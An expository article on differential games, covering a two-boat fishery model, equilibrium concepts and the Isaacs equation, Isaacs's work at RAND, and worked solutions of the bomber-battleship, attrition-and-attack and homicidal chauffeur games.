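# Differential games: from Isaacs's military problems to advertising, pricing and pollution

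## What a differential game is

A differential game is a mathematical model of a contest in continuous time. Two or more players act at every moment, their actions together change a shared situation, and each player's result depends on how that situation develops. The word "differential" refers to the differential equation that describes how fast the situation changes at each instant, given the players' actions. Rufus Isaacs of the RAND Corporation coined the name in the early 1950s and worked out the definition in *Differential Games II* (1954).

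For about fifteen years the theory dealt almost entirely with strict opponents, typically a pursuer and an evader. Starr, in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1969), objected that this leaves out most economic rivalry, where competitors also share some interests, and sketched models of advertising, wage bargaining and international trade. Economists were slow to adopt the idea. The economist Aart de Zeeuw explains in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (2024) that differential games suit economics because so many of its problems involve a stock (of capital, pollution, knowledge or a natural resource) that changes as people act.

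### The state, the controls and the payoffs

Two people own boats on the same lake and live by selling the fish. Alberto Bressan (2017), a mathematician at Penn State University, uses a lake with a single harvester to introduce control theory; a second boat turns the problem into a game. Write $x(t)$ for the amount of fish at time $t$, and $u_1(t)$ and $u_2(t)$ for the two owners' fishing efforts. Then

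$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x (M - x) - x u_1 - x u_2 .$$

Here $M$ is the largest population the lake can support and $\alpha$ sets how fast the fish multiply. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or the lake is nearly full, and fastest in between. Each boat's catch is effort times stock, because the same hours of fishing bring in more when fish are plentiful.

The amount of fish is the *state* of this game. In general, the state is the list of quantities that describes the situation at a given moment. According to Starr, the list must be long enough that anyone who knows the state now, and everything the players will do from now on, can work out the future. If young fish did not breed, the state would need two numbers rather than a single headcount, one for young fish and one for adults. The efforts are the *controls*, the quantities a player chooses at each moment from an allowed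 range.

Suppose, for example, that fish are measured in thousands and time in years, with $M = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If nobody fishes, a stock of 5 thousand grows at a rate of 2.5 thousand a year. If each of the two owners fishes with an effort of 0.25, each lands 1.25 thousand fish a year. Their combined catch equals the growth, so the stock stays at 5 thousand, which is called a *steady state*.

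For any two-player game of this type the equation has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u_1, u_2), \qquad x(0) = x_0 ,$$

sometimes with time as an extra argument of $f$. Player $i$ (1 or 2) wants to maximise a *payoff*

$$J_i = \int_0^T e^{-rt} F_i(x, u_1, u_2)\, dt + e^{-rT} G_i(x(T)) .$$

The running payoff $F_i$ is what player $i$ earns at each moment. For a boat owner it could be $p u_i x - \tfrac{1}{2} c u_i^2$, the price $p$ times the catch, minus a cost that grows with the square of effort. The final payoff $G_i$ depends on the final state. An owner who plans to sell the boat and the fishing rights at time $T$ will get more for them if fish remain in the lake. Without a term like this, neither owner would have any reason to leave fish behind.

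The horizon $T$ can be a fixed time, or it can be infinite, in which case there is no final payoff. Pursuit games end at capture, so the state determines when play stops.

The factor $e^{-rt}$ discounts later money at the rate $r$. As Border explains in *Introduction to Capital Theory* (2010), a euro put in a savings account today earns interest, so a euro due later is worth less than a euro now. At 5% a year, 1,000 euros due in ten years are worth 614 euros today if the bank adds interest annually, and 607 if it adds interest continuously, the case represented by $e^{-rt}$. Engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimise, which reverses every inequality below.

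### Strict opponents and partial rivals

In a *zero-sum* game one player's gain equals the other's loss, so $J_1 + J_2 = 0$. The two boat owners' game is not zero-sum, because an empty lake ruins both. It would be if they stopped selling fish and only bet on their catches, with whoever lands less by the end of the season paying the other for the difference. A single number $J$, Player 1's catch minus Player 2's, would then determine both payoffs, and Player 1 would try to raise it while Player 2 tried to lower it.

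A *saddle point* of a zero-sum game is a pair of strategies $(u_1^*, u_2^*)$ such that, for every alternative $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$J(u_1, u_2^*) \le J(u_1^*, u_2^*) \le J(u_1^*, u_2) .$$

The left-hand inequality means that Player 1 cannot raise $J$ by changing strategy alone, and the right-hand one means that Player 2 cannot lower it that way. The middle term is the value of the game. Player 1 can guarantee at least this value whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 can keep $J$ from exceeding it whatever Player 1 does.

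Some zero-sum games have no saddle point. Bressan's tutorial *Noncooperative Differential Games* (2011) gives the example of two people who each show a coin, one winning if the faces match and the other if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by turning their own coin over. A player who had to show first would always lose. Bressan proves that, under mild technical conditions, a saddle point exists exactly when neither player is worse off for going first.

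When the payoffs are not strictly opposed, the corresponding idea is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies with

$$J_1(u_1, u_2^*) \le J_1(u_1^*, u_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(u_1^*, u_2) \le J_2(u_1^*, u_2^*)$$

for every alternative. With more players there is one such inequality for each. Put $J_2 = -J_1$ and the pair collapses into the saddle-point condition, so a saddle point is simply a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

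The resemblance can mislead, though, because all saddle points of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, whereas a nonzero-sum game can have several equilibria with quite different payoffs. Starr also warns against calling a Nash equilibrium "optimal", since another set of strategies would almost always leave every player better off. On the lake, both owners might earn more if both fished less, but neither would gain by fishing less alone.

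### What the players can observe

So far "strategy" has meant any way of choosing a control, but the inequalities above have no definite meaning until we specify which strategies the players may use. Bressan assumes throughout that each player knows the equation of motion, both payoffs, the starting state and the time. Games differ in what the players can observe once play begins.

An *open-loop strategy* is a plan $u_i(t)$, fixed at the start, that depends only on time. It suits an owner who hires a crew on a ten-year contract for set hours, or who cannot count the fish. A *feedback strategy* is a rule $u_i(t, x)$ that also depends on the current state. An owner with a good echo sounder could use one. Economists often call feedback strategies Markov strategies. Many authors also call them "closed-loop", which Lambertini criticises in *Differential Games in Industrial Economics* because a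 strictly closed-loop strategy may also depend on the starting state.

With one player and no chance events, the distinction hardly matters, because the efforts that the best rule prescribes from the starting state, listed in order, are the best plan. Starr and Ho showed in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1968) that this does not hold with two players, even without chance events, and the lake example shows why.

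Suppose the fishery is in the steady state with 5 thousand fish and an effort of 0.25 from each boat. Player 2 could be following a fixed plan of 0.25 for ever, the rule $u_2 = 0.05x$, or the rule $u_2 = 0.5 - 0.05x$. All three give 0.25 while the stock is at 5 thousand, so nobody watching the lake could tell them apart. Now suppose Player 1 permanently raises effort to 0.35 and the stock settles again.

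| Player 2's strategy | New stock | Player 1's yearly catch (before: 1,250) | Player 2's yearly catch (before: 1,250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, 0.25 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Eases off when fish are scarce, $0.05x$ | about 4,330 | about 1,520 | about 940 |
| Works harder when fish are scarce, $0.5 - 0.05x$ | 3,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The pairs in the table need not be equilibria. But Player 1's reward for overfishing depends on how Player 2 reacts to the smaller stock, even though all three strategies look identical until Player 1 does something different. A pair of strategies can therefore be a Nash equilibrium when the rival follows a plan but not when the rival follows a rule. The size of the gap between the two kinds of equilibrium remains a research question, which *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026) examines.

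This problem is less serious in zero-sum games. Bernhard notes in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (2015) that a saddle point in open-loop plans remains one when the players may also use feedback. But feedback can produce a saddle point where open-loop plans alone have none, and it is essential in pursuit problems.

Which assumption is better depends on whether the players can see the state and whether anything binds them to their plans. If disease killed half the fish, an open-loop plan would still send the boats out as before, but an owner free to reconsider would abandon it. For this reason Rincón-Zapatero, in *What Does a Dynamic Oligopoly Maximize?* (2024), regards open-loop equilibria as not credible in general and works with *Markov-perfect* equilibria: feedback strategies that satisfy the Nash inequalities from every possible state and date, including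 those that play would never reach. De Zeeuw agrees but adds that watching the state and reworking a strategy may be costly, in which case the fixed plan is the realistic one.

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader announces a strategy and a follower then chooses a reply. In other games, each player learns of the other's actions only after a delay. Owners who have agreed to fish lightly can then punish one who cheats, but Bressan points out that the punishment may also hurt the punisher, so the threat may not be believable.

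### The problem with one player

When the rival's strategy is fixed, each player faces an ordinary problem of *optimal control*, with one decision-maker, one state equation and one payoff. The conditions used to find a Nash equilibrium are built from the methods for solving that problem.

Suppose one owner has the lake alone, with no final date. Let the *value function* $V(x)$ be the most the owner can earn from now on, in today's money, when the stock is $x$. Split the future into a short stretch of length $\Delta t$ and everything after it:

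$$V(x) = \max_u \left\{ F(x,u)\,\Delta t + e^{-r\Delta t}\, V\big(x + f(x,u)\,\Delta t\big) \right\} .$$

The split is legitimate because the remainder of a best course of action must itself be best from wherever the first stretch leads. For small $\Delta t$, the discount factor is close to $1 - r\Delta t$ and the later value is close to $V(x) + V'(x) f(x,u)\Delta t$. Put these in, cancel $V(x)$ from both sides and divide by $\Delta t$. What remains is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*:

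$$r V(x) = \max_u \left\{ F(x,u) + V'(x) f(x,u) \right\} .$$

The left side is the interest the owner could earn by selling the lake for $V(x)$ and banking the money. The right side is the largest total the owner can get from the present return plus the change in the lake's future worth. If there is a final date $T$, $V$ also depends on time, the left side becomes $rV - \partial V/\partial t$, and $V$ must equal the final payoff $G$ at $T$.

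For the lake with the running payoff given earlier, the maximum is at $u = x\,(p - V'(x))/c$. If a fish sells for 4 euros and one more live fish in the lake would add 1.50 euros to the owner's future earnings, the owner should fish as if the price were 2.50 euros.

That 1.50 is the *costate*, or shadow price, usually written $\lambda$. Along the best path it equals $V'(x)$, the marginal value of the state. The economic interpretation goes back to Dorfman's *An Economic Interpretation of Optimal Control Theory* (1969). Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2023) present it as a balance in which, at every instant, the last bit of immediate gain should match the value of the resulting change in the stock.

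The costate also gives a second route to the solution, the *maximum principle* of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. At each moment the owner picks the control that maximises $H = F + \lambda f$, the *Hamiltonian*, while $\lambda$ itself moves according to

$$r\lambda = \frac{d\lambda}{dt} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \lambda \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} .$$

Interest on the value of a fish must equal the rise in that value, plus what the fish adds to current earnings, plus the value of what it adds to the growth of the stock. The starting state is known, and at the end $\lambda$ must equal the slope of the final payoff, $G'(x(T))$. The task is to find a path that satisfies both the starting and the end conditions.

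With one player, the two routes lead to the same answer. Lambertini cautions against assuming that costates can be read as shadow prices in games, because there they do not always measure worth correctly. The lake example suggests that this is because a costate calculated against a fixed plan omits the other player's reaction. A fish left in the water is worth less to Player 1 if it draws out Player 2's boat.

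### Why continuous time

A modeller can instead divide time into discrete steps, and Lambertini remarks that the same games then behave in much the same way. But aircraft move continuously rather than in turns, and a discrete model needs a step length, which is usually arbitrary. Continuous time also makes calculation easier. In the derivation above, shrinking $\Delta t$ replaced a comparison between the values of two different stocks with a slope at a single stock, which lets us use calculus.

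In continuous time, some sensible-looking strategies cease to make sense. An example is the rule "fish flat out above 5 thousand, stay in port at 5 thousand or below", for a boat that can catch fish faster than they breed. At exactly 5 thousand the boat is in port, so the stock must grow, but as soon as it does, the boat goes out and the stock must fall. No path $x(t)$ satisfies the equation. With daily steps, the boat would simply go out on some days and not on others. Forbidding jumps in the rules would avoid the problem, but Bernhard reports that many games need discontinuous rules for their solution, so deciding which rules to admit became a large part of the theory.

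The other difficulty is computation. A value function assigns a value to every possible state, and a grid with 100 points per state variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Bernhard put the practical limit at three or four variables, counting time where it matters. The difficulty is worse for feedback equilibria of nonzero-sum games. Bressan shows that with more than one state variable, the equations for the players' value functions are generically *ill-posed*, meaning that a tiny change in the data can produce a wildly different solution. Bernhard and Bressan both make an exception for *linear-quadratic games*, where $f$ is linear and the payoffs are quadratic in the states and controls. The value function can then also be quadratic, so finding it only requires finding a few coefficients.

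## Isaacs at RAND and the division of weapons between two uses

Isaacs was born in New York in 1914. He took an engineering degree at MIT, worked for an air-conditioning company, and then earned a doctorate in mathematics at Columbia University. During the Second World War he worked on aircraft propellers, and afterwards on missile guidance at North American Aviation. In 1948 he joined RAND, which worked mainly on military problems for the US Air Force.

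*Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the University of St Andrews's MacTutor archive on the history of mathematics, reproduces Isaacs's account of how the theory began. His colleagues were proposing rules for steering a missile towards an enemy aircraft, such as following a collision course or keeping the aircraft at a constant bearing from the missile. For each rule, somebody could think of a manoeuvre that would make the missile miss. Isaacs concluded that working out how the missile should pursue also required asking how the aircraft should evade, which made the problem one of game theory.

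His first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, followed in November 1951. It included a car chasing a pedestrian, which later became the best-known problem in the field, and a chase on a street grid. In the grid chase, a fugitive on foot moves one block at a time in any direction, while a police car moves two blocks but cannot turn left or make a U-turn.

MacTutor also records that colleagues were keen on the idea at first, but Isaacs was soon hearing "Too hard", "Not rigorous" and "No existence theorem". A planned joint project came to nothing. A mathematical journal rejected *Games of Pursuit*. Isaacs later thought the rejection understandable, since he judged the paper's treatment of continuous games crude and slightly wrong. He asked RAND for a team, or failing that for long-term support to work alone, and got neither.

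Isaacs tried the method on an industrial question in *A problem in programming steel production and its solution* (1953), which treats steel output as an allocation problem. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (2003), Isaacs summarised his research in four memoranda at the end of 1954 and the beginning of 1955, and left RAND that winter. The first memorandum, *Differential Games I*, introduces the basic concepts through games of pursuit, battle and aiming.

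The theory stayed in internal papers for another ten years while Isaacs worked for aircraft companies and defence institutes. Revised versions of the four memoranda became the first four chapters of *Differential Games* (1965), the book that made the subject widely known. It won that year's Lanchester Prize from the Operations Research Society of America. In the preface, which MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* reprints, Isaacs conceded that some readers would think it heresy to leave out existence theorems. He replied that he had found the new phenomena only by working on specific problems.

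### Who was first

Isaacs built his method on the principle that if both players play well from now until the end, they also play well from any position they pass through on the way. He called this the *tenet of transition*. Bernhard identifies it with the principle of optimality, which made Richard Bellman, a mathematician also at RAND, famous as the inventor of *dynamic programming*. This method solves a problem in stages, working back from the last one.

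In *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, Pesch and Plail (2012) report a story recalled by the mathematician Wendell Fleming, who also worked at RAND. Bellman gave a seminar on some optimisation problems, and Isaacs remarked that his own methods would solve them as well. Bellman disagreed, and the two repeated themselves several times. Isaacs ended the exchange with a line adapted from Lewis Carroll: "If the Bellman says it three times, it must be true."

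Isaacs maintained that Bellman's principle was a special case of his own tenet and had appeared in the RAND seminars a little after it. But he had come to see the tenet as a truism, and his book mentioned it only by name, which he regretted once the rival versions became famous. Breitner finds rudimentary precursors of both dynamic programming and Pontryagin's maximum principle in the 1951 paper.

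Others have claims at least as early. Magnus Hestenes, a third RAND mathematician, wrote in a 1950 memorandum on aircraft climb paths that the best control must maximise the Hamiltonian. Pesch and Plail note that he assumed the control never reaches the edge of its allowed range, which rules out a pilot at full throttle. Pontryagin's group in Moscow removed that restriction in 1956, then argued over who deserved the credit. Isaacs wrote in his preface that he first saw their book in March 1963, a few days after finishing his manuscript. Pesch and Plail also trace Bellman's equation back to work that Constantin Carathéodory published in 1926. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, finds the same recursive reasoning in a French engineer's wartime study of how much water to release from reservoirs.

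On this evidence, nobody at RAND can claim sole credit for the one-player principle. Isaacs has a much stronger claim where there are two opponents. His nearest competitor, D. L. Kelendzheridze, extended the Moscow group's method to a pursuit problem around 1961, but Bernhard notes that this work lacked feedback strategies.

### The bomber and the battleship

Isaacs's general method assumes that both players can see the current state. While still developing it, he studied a problem in which one of them cannot. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, the crew of a battleship in mid-ocean know that an enemy bomber is overhead but not when it will strike. The bomber has one bomb and perfect aim, but a time $T$ passes between its last sighting of the ship and the explosion, so it must aim at the ship's predicted position.

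If the ship's top speed is $v$, it could be anywhere in a disc of radius $vT$ when the bomb lands. Any fixed plan for steering or aiming would lose to an opponent who knew it, so both sides must randomise. If only a single moment mattered, the ship would do best to be equally likely to be anywhere in the disc. But it can reach the edge only by sailing straight, so to make the edge as likely as the middle it would have to sail straight very often. The bomber would then wait until it saw a straight course and extrapolate.

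Isaacs could not solve this version, so he replaced the ocean with a row of points. The ship jumps one point to the left or right in each unit of time, and the bomber knows every position except the most recent ones. With a lag of one jump, the ship tosses a coin to choose each jump, the bomber tosses a coin to choose between the two possible positions, and the chance of a hit is 1/2.

With a lag of two jumps there are three possible positions, and the ship would like to reach each with probability 1/3, but it cannot keep this up. After a jump to the left, it would have to go left again with probability 2/3 and turn with probability 1/3. After a turn, it would have to jump right again with certainty to give the right-hand position its full third. A bomber that saw the turn would therefore know the next jump, and could choose between the two remaining positions with at least an even chance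 of a hit.

The ship can do better with a simpler rule: turn with probability $x$ at every jump, and otherwise keep going. Relative to the last point where the bomber saw it, the ship is then

- two points further on with probability $(1-x)^2$,
- back at the same point with probability $(1-x)x + x^2 = x$,
- two points back with probability $x(1-x)$.

The bomber will aim at whichever is most likely. The third probability is always smaller than the second, so the ship should make the first two equal:

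$$x = (1-x)^2, \qquad x = \frac{3-\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.382 .$$

The ship can hold the chance of a hit to 38.2%, no matter when the bomber strikes, by turning 38.2% of the time. That chance is the value of the game, and Isaacs reports that the ship has no other optimal strategy.

The bomber has no optimal strategy. It can guarantee a result as close to 38.2% as it likes, but not 38.2% itself, because the equations for its best probability of firing give zero at the start. If the bomber holds its fire, it is in the same position one jump later, so if it followed the equations exactly, it would never drop the bomb. It has to fire with some small positive probability, and a smaller one would always have been slightly better.

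Isaacs credits the mathematician Lester Dubins with solving the two-jump game first. Isaacs had meant to continue to longer lags and eventually return to the open ocean, but two jumps took several people considerable effort. In 1971, Washburn's *An Introduction to Evasion Games* was still presenting new results for a lag of four.

### From the tenet of transition to the Isaacs equation

When both players can see the state, the tenet of transition leads to an equation for the value of the game. The derivation follows the one for a single fishing-boat owner, except that two people now choose.

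Let $V(x,t)$ be the value when the state is $x$ at time $t$, with Player 1 maximising and Player 2 minimising. According to the tenet, the value now is the result of best play over a short time $\Delta t$, followed by the value at the new position:

$$V(x,t) = \max_{u_1}\min_{u_2}\left\{F\,\Delta t + V(x+f\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t)\right\}.$$

Letting $\Delta t$ shrink then gives the *Isaacs equation*:

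$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \max_{u_1}\min_{u_2}\left\{F(x,u_1,u_2) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\, f_i(x,u_1,u_2)\right\}.$$

At the final time $V$ equals the final payoff, or zero if there is none.

The maximum comes before the minimum here, as though Player 1 had to choose first and Player 2 could respond. The equation describes a game with simultaneous choices only if the opposite order gives the same value, a requirement known as *Isaacs's condition*. The condition fails if the players match coins at every instant, because whoever shows their coin first always loses.

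The condition holds whenever the expression in braces splits into one part containing only $u_1$ and another containing only $u_2$, because neither player's choice then affects the other's best choice. Bernhard notes that pursuit games meet the condition automatically, because each side steers only its own vehicle.

Isaacs's critics at RAND had a valid objection about existence, because the derivation assumes that $V$ has a slope everywhere, and in many games it has kinks or jumps. Bernhard describes how *viscosity solutions*, a definition of "solution" that allows kinks, closed this gap in the 1980s. For a large class of games satisfying Isaacs's condition, the value exists and is the equation's only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution.

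To solve a particular game, Isaacs worked backwards. The value is known at the end, so its slopes there are known too, and they determine what each player should do in the last moments. That in turn determines the slopes slightly earlier.

### The war of attrition and attack

Two countries are fighting a war that will end on a known date. Each has a stock of weapons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and produces new ones at constant rates $m_1$ and $m_2$. Each can use its weapons for *attrition*, destroying the other side's weapons, or for *attack*, contributing directly to the war. Let $\phi$ be the share of its weapons that side 1 uses for attrition, and $\psi$ the share that side 2 uses. Then

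$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = m_1 - c_1\psi x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = m_2 - c_2\phi x_1 .$$

A side 2 weapon used for attrition destroys $c_1$ of side 1's weapons per day, and a side 1 weapon destroys $c_2$ of side 2's. The payoff is the difference between the two sides' total effort on the attack,

$$J = \int_0^T \left[(1-\phi)x_1 - (1-\psi)x_2\right] dt ,$$

which side 1 maximises and side 2 minimises. Take $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.1$ per day, so that side 2 is twice as good at attrition. The solution below applies only while both stocks stay positive.

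**What a weapon is worth.** Let $\lambda_1 = \partial V/\partial x_1$ and $\lambda_2 = -\partial V/\partial x_2$. These are the costates, with the sign of the second reversed so that each measures what one more weapon is worth to its owner. The expression in braces in the Isaacs equation becomes

$$x_1 - x_2 + \lambda_1 m_1 - \lambda_2 m_2 + \phi x_1(c_2\lambda_2 - 1) - \psi x_2(c_1\lambda_1 - 1).$$

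No term contains both $\phi$ and $\psi$, so Isaacs's condition holds. Side 1 should put everything into attrition if $c_2\lambda_2 > 1$ and everything into attack if $c_2\lambda_2 < 1$. The rule for side 2 is the same with $c_1\lambda_1$. A weapon used for attack scores 1 per day, so if it could instead destroy 0.2 enemy weapons per day, attrition is better only when each enemy weapon is worth more than 5.

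**How the worth changes.** Let $s$ be the number of days left. Differentiating the Isaacs equation with respect to each stock gives

$$\frac{d\lambda_1}{ds} = \max(1,\; c_2\lambda_2), \qquad \frac{d\lambda_2}{ds} = \max(1,\; c_1\lambda_1).$$

On the final date, a weapon is worth nothing to either side. Each extra day of war adds to its worth whatever it can contribute that day in the better of its two uses.

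In the last five days both sides attack, because weapons are worth too little by then to justify destroying them. Each worth is 1 higher for every day left, so $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = s$, where $s$ is the number of days left. At $s = 5$, side 2's test quantity, $0.2\lambda_1$, is 1, while side 1's, $0.1\lambda_2$, is only 0.5, so side 2 switches from attrition to attack.

**Before that.** When more than five days remain, side 2 uses its weapons for attrition and side 1 still attacks. Side 1's weapons still gain 1 per day, so $\lambda_1 = s$. Side 2's gain $0.2s$ per day, and starting from a worth of 5 at $s=5$ this gives

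$$\lambda_2 = 5 + \int_5^s 0.2\,r\,dr = 0.1s^2 + 2.5 .$$

Side 1 switches when $0.1\lambda_2 = 1$, so $\lambda_2 = 10$, $s^2 = 75$ and $s \approx 8.66$. For any $c_1 > c_2$ the two switches come at

$$s = \frac{1}{c_1} \quad\text{(side 2)}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{c_1}\sqrt{\frac{2c_1}{c_2}-1} \quad\text{(side 1)},$$

the times that Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki (2024) derive in *On Isaac's War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach*.

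With more than 8.66 days left, both sides use all their weapons for attrition. Both worths keep rising as the time left increases, so neither test quantity falls below 1 again and there are no other switches.

| Days left | Side 1 | Side 2 | Worth of a side 1 weapon | Worth of a side 2 weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 8.66 | attrition | attrition | above 8.66 | above 10 |
| 8.66 to 5 | attack | attrition | falls from 8.66 to 5 | falls from 10 to 5 |
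| 5 to 0 | attack | attack | falls from 5 to 0 | falls from 5 to 0 |

The side that is worse at attrition gives it up first. Side 1 would continue attrition until only 5 days remained if its weapons were as good at it as side 2's.

The value of the game is

$$V = \lambda_1x_1 - \lambda_2x_2 + \int_0^s (m_1\lambda_1 - m_2\lambda_2)\,dr ,$$

the worth of the existing weapons plus that of the weapons still to be produced. Suppose eight days remain, each side has 1,000 weapons and each produces 50 a day. Then $\lambda_1 = 8$, $\lambda_2 = 8.9$ and $V = -945$, so side 2 comes out ahead by 945 weapon-days of attack. We can check this by keeping side 1 on the attack and varying the moment when side 2 joins it.

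| Side 2 switches to attack with | Payoff $J$ (side 2 wants it low) |
|---|---|
| 8 days left | 0 |
| 6 days left | −833 |
| 5 days left | −945 |
| 4 days left | −827 |
| 3 days left | −458 |

Side 1 cannot improve its result either. With eight days left, briefly moving a weapon from attack to attrition would subtract 1 per day from that result and add only $0.1 \times 8.9 = 0.89$.

Benghebrid and colleagues set out to prove rigorously the solution Isaacs had found heuristically. Their switching times are right, but their printed value function for the period between the switches leaves out several terms, including $x_2/(2c_1)$, so it jumps at five days, where it should be continuous. The omission also affects their check that side 1 has no reason to deviate. Under the printed check, side 1 could go on attacking with up to 10 days left. With the omission corrected, the limit is 8.66 days.

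They also conclude that side 2 is likely to win in the end, but this does not follow from its advantage in attrition alone. If side 1 has 2,000 weapons in the example instead of 1,000, the value is $+7{,}055$ and side 1 is well ahead.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The requirement that both stocks stay positive limits where the formula applies. In the model, a weapon destroys the same number of enemy weapons per day however few are left. The combat equations of the engineer Frederick Lanchester, which marketing researchers later borrowed, share this feature. Suppose side 1 has only 400 weapons with eight days left. Side 2's attrition would wipe them out in about two and a half days. From then on, side 2 needs only $m_1/c_1 = 250$ weapons to destroy new ones as fast as side 1 produces them. The other 870 or so have no enemy weapons left to destroy and should attack at once, although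 the formula would keep them on attrition until day three. Benghebrid and colleagues show that Isaacs treated only one of the cases that arise when stocks can run out. For some of the other cases, they found no explicit formula and relied on numerical tests.

The switching times don't depend on either side's stock or production rate. Although the model assumes full information, each side can therefore follow its optimal strategy without knowing how many weapons the enemy has or how it is using them, as long as neither is close to running out. Neither side gains by being unpredictable, unlike the bomber and the battleship. Both do need to know how effective the weapons are. If $c_2$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, side 1 should switch with 13.2 days left instead of 8.66.

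Not every attrition game is so well behaved. *Some Differential Games of Tactical Interest* discusses the conditions that guarantee a saddle point in attrition games. It also re-solves a game about supporting weapons that the analyst H. K. Weiss had first solved heuristically.

The payoff is a more serious problem, because the switch to attack results largely from the choice of payoff. If the two governments cared only about the difference in weapons on the final day, perhaps because peace talks were to follow, attacking would gain them nothing and both would continue attrition to the end. Isaacs was aware of such difficulties. According to the table of contents that the bookseller AbeBooks gives for his book, a later chapter has a second version of this game, next to a section on pitfalls in adapting game theory to warfare. In his introduction he wrote that very little had come of the early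 hopes for game theory in warfare. He blamed the difficulty of problems with two opponents and the lack of methods for getting actual answers.

The least realistic assumption is that both sides know when the war will end, and the solution depends on it completely because both switches are counted back from that date. Suppose instead that the war could end at any moment, with the same chance every day and an average of four days remaining. A weapon on the attack would then always be worth 4. The test quantities would stay at 0.8 for side 2 and 0.4 for side 1, both below 1, so both sides would attack throughout the war.

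One way to make the end date more realistic is to tie it to something the commanders can observe. In *An Allocation Problem of Support Fire in Combat as a Differential Game*, Kawara (1973) studied how to divide supporting fire between the enemy's main units and its support units while one side's troops advance. The game ends when the troops make contact with the enemy, and both sides can estimate when that will happen from the distance and the speed of the advance.

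## The car and the pedestrian: when can a faster pursuer be escaped?

A car chases a pedestrian across an empty car park without edges. The car is faster, but it cannot turn more tightly than a fixed radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Isaacs posed this problem in *Games of Pursuit* and called it the *homicidal chauffeur*. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) explains that the macabre story stood in for military problems and made the work easier to publish. Researchers still often use it as an unclassified substitute for missile defence, according to *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* (Becker and Garcia, 2018).

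### Two numbers and two coordinates

We measure length in turning radii of the car, and time in units of the time the car needs to drive one turning radius, so the car has speed 1 and turning radius 1. The pedestrian's speed is $\mu$, and the car catches the pedestrian when the distance between them falls to $l$, the *capture radius*. A pedestrian at least as fast as the car can always get away, so we assume $\mu < 1$.

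For example, if the car drives at 10 m/s with a turning radius of 15 m and the pedestrian runs at 5 m/s, then $\mu = 0.5$ and one unit of time is 1.5 seconds. A capture radius of 3 m means $l = 0.2$.

The situation seems to need five numbers, two for each player's position and one for the car's heading. But only the pedestrian's position as seen from the car matters. Put the origin at the car, with the $y$ axis pointing straight ahead and the $x$ axis to the right. Let $u$ be the car's steering, from $-1$ (hard left) to $1$ (hard right), and $\psi$ the direction in which the pedestrian runs, measured clockwise from the car's heading. Then

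$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -yu + \mu\sin\psi, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = xu - 1 + \mu\cos\psi .$$

The $-1$ comes from the car's forward motion, which brings everything ahead closer. The terms with $u$ appear because the axes turn with the car. When the driver steers right, a pedestrian ahead moves left across the windscreen. The pedestrian's direction is a control rather than a state because it can change instantly.

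Isaacs separated two problems. The *game of kind* concerns only whether the car can force a capture from a given starting position. In the *game of degree*, the payoff is the time until capture, which the driver tries to minimise and the pedestrian tries to maximise. The game of kind comes first, because the capture time is infinite from any position where the pedestrian can escape.

### Where contact can happen

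Suppose the pedestrian is exactly on the capture circle, at an angle $\varphi$ from straight ahead. At that instant steering has no effect on the distance, because turning the car only swings its axes round. The car's forward motion shortens the distance at the rate $\cos\varphi$, and a pedestrian running directly away lengthens it at the rate $\mu$. The car can therefore force contact only where

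$$\cos\varphi > \mu .$$

Isaacs called this arc the *usable part* of the circle. For a pedestrian moving at half the car's speed, it extends 60 degrees to each side of the car's heading. A pedestrian anywhere else on the circle can step clear.

### The barrier

At the edge of the usable part, neither player can change the distance in their own favour. Isaacs traced the play that leads to this edge backwards in time. It forms a curve, which he called a *barrier*, and which mathematicians also describe as *semipermeable*. With best play the state stays exactly on the curve. The driver can prevent the pedestrian from crossing it in one direction, and the pedestrian can prevent the driver from forcing a crossing in the other. If $n$ is the direction at right angles to the curve and $f$ the motion given by the two equations above, the condition is

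$$\min_u \max_\psi \; n\cdot f = 0 .$$

There is one barrier on each side of the car, and the two are mirror images. On the right-hand one the car steers hard right throughout, and the pedestrian runs in a straight line across the ground. Let $\tau$ be the time left until contact and $A = \arcsin\mu$. Integrating the equations of motion backwards gives

$$x = 1-\cos\tau + (l-\mu\tau)\cos(A-\tau), \qquad y = \sin\tau + (l-\mu\tau)\sin(A-\tau),$$

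a curve that Marchal derives in *Analytical Study of a Case of the Homicidal Chauffeur Game Problem* with the maximum principle.

As $\tau$ increases from zero, the curve leaves the capture circle and bends in towards the line straight ahead of the car. Differentiating $x$ shows that it comes closest at $\tau = A$, at the point

$$x = l - \left(\sqrt{1-\mu^2} + \mu\arcsin\mu - 1\right), \qquad y = \mu .$$

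Write $l^*$ for the expression in brackets. If $l$ is greater than $l^*$, the two barriers leave a corridor between them, which is $2(l-l^*)$ wide at its narrowest. Once the pedestrian is inside the corridor, the driver can keep the pedestrian there until contact. The driver can also always get the pedestrian into it eventually, by driving off and lining up from a distance. If $l$ is less than $l^*$, the barriers cross and the corridor closes. So the car is certain to catch the pedestrian from every start only if

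$$l > \sqrt{1-\mu^2} + \mu\arcsin\mu - 1 .$$
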